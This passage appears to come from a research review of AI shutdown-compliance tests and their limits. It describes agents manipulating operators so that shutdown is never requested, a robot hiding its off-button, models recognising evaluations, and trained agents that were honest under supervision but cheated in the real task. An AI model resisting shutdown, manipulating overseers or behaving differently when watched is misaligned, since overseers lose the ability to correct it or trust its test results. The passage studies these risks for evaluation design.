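These tests measure only compliance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The coffee robot that locks its button in a cupboard would too, because it obeys any press that gets through. The tests also cover only goals that users give the model, so they cannot show whether it would resist for the sake of a goal it learned in training, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar worry about.

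### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, it rose from 0.43 before the request to 0.79 after it. Transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic as real use. However, these estimates do not show what the tested models themselves suspected.

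*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the institute's test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model usually suspects it is being evaluated, good results may describe only how it acts when it suspects this, though the finding does not mean that the suspicion made the model behave better.

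Training can produce an agent that behaves differently in tests and in real tasks, without anyone intending it. In Langlois and Everitt's oversight experiment, the agents trained with evolution strategies were honest in the simulation that the supervisor checked and cheated in the real task. Such an agent would appear fully compliant in a shutdown test that it could recognise. The same caution applies to DReST, because its test prompts openly state the shutdown times and what the agent must give up to change them.

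Biyani and colleagues found that SWE-chat transcripts looked less like tests when the request came later: the judges' average score fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones. They suggest that future tests put the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where an agent can affect whether a request arrives. Researchers could then measure indifference in Soares and colleagues' sense by varying how much of its normal goal the agent must give up to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, and checking whether it gives up any.
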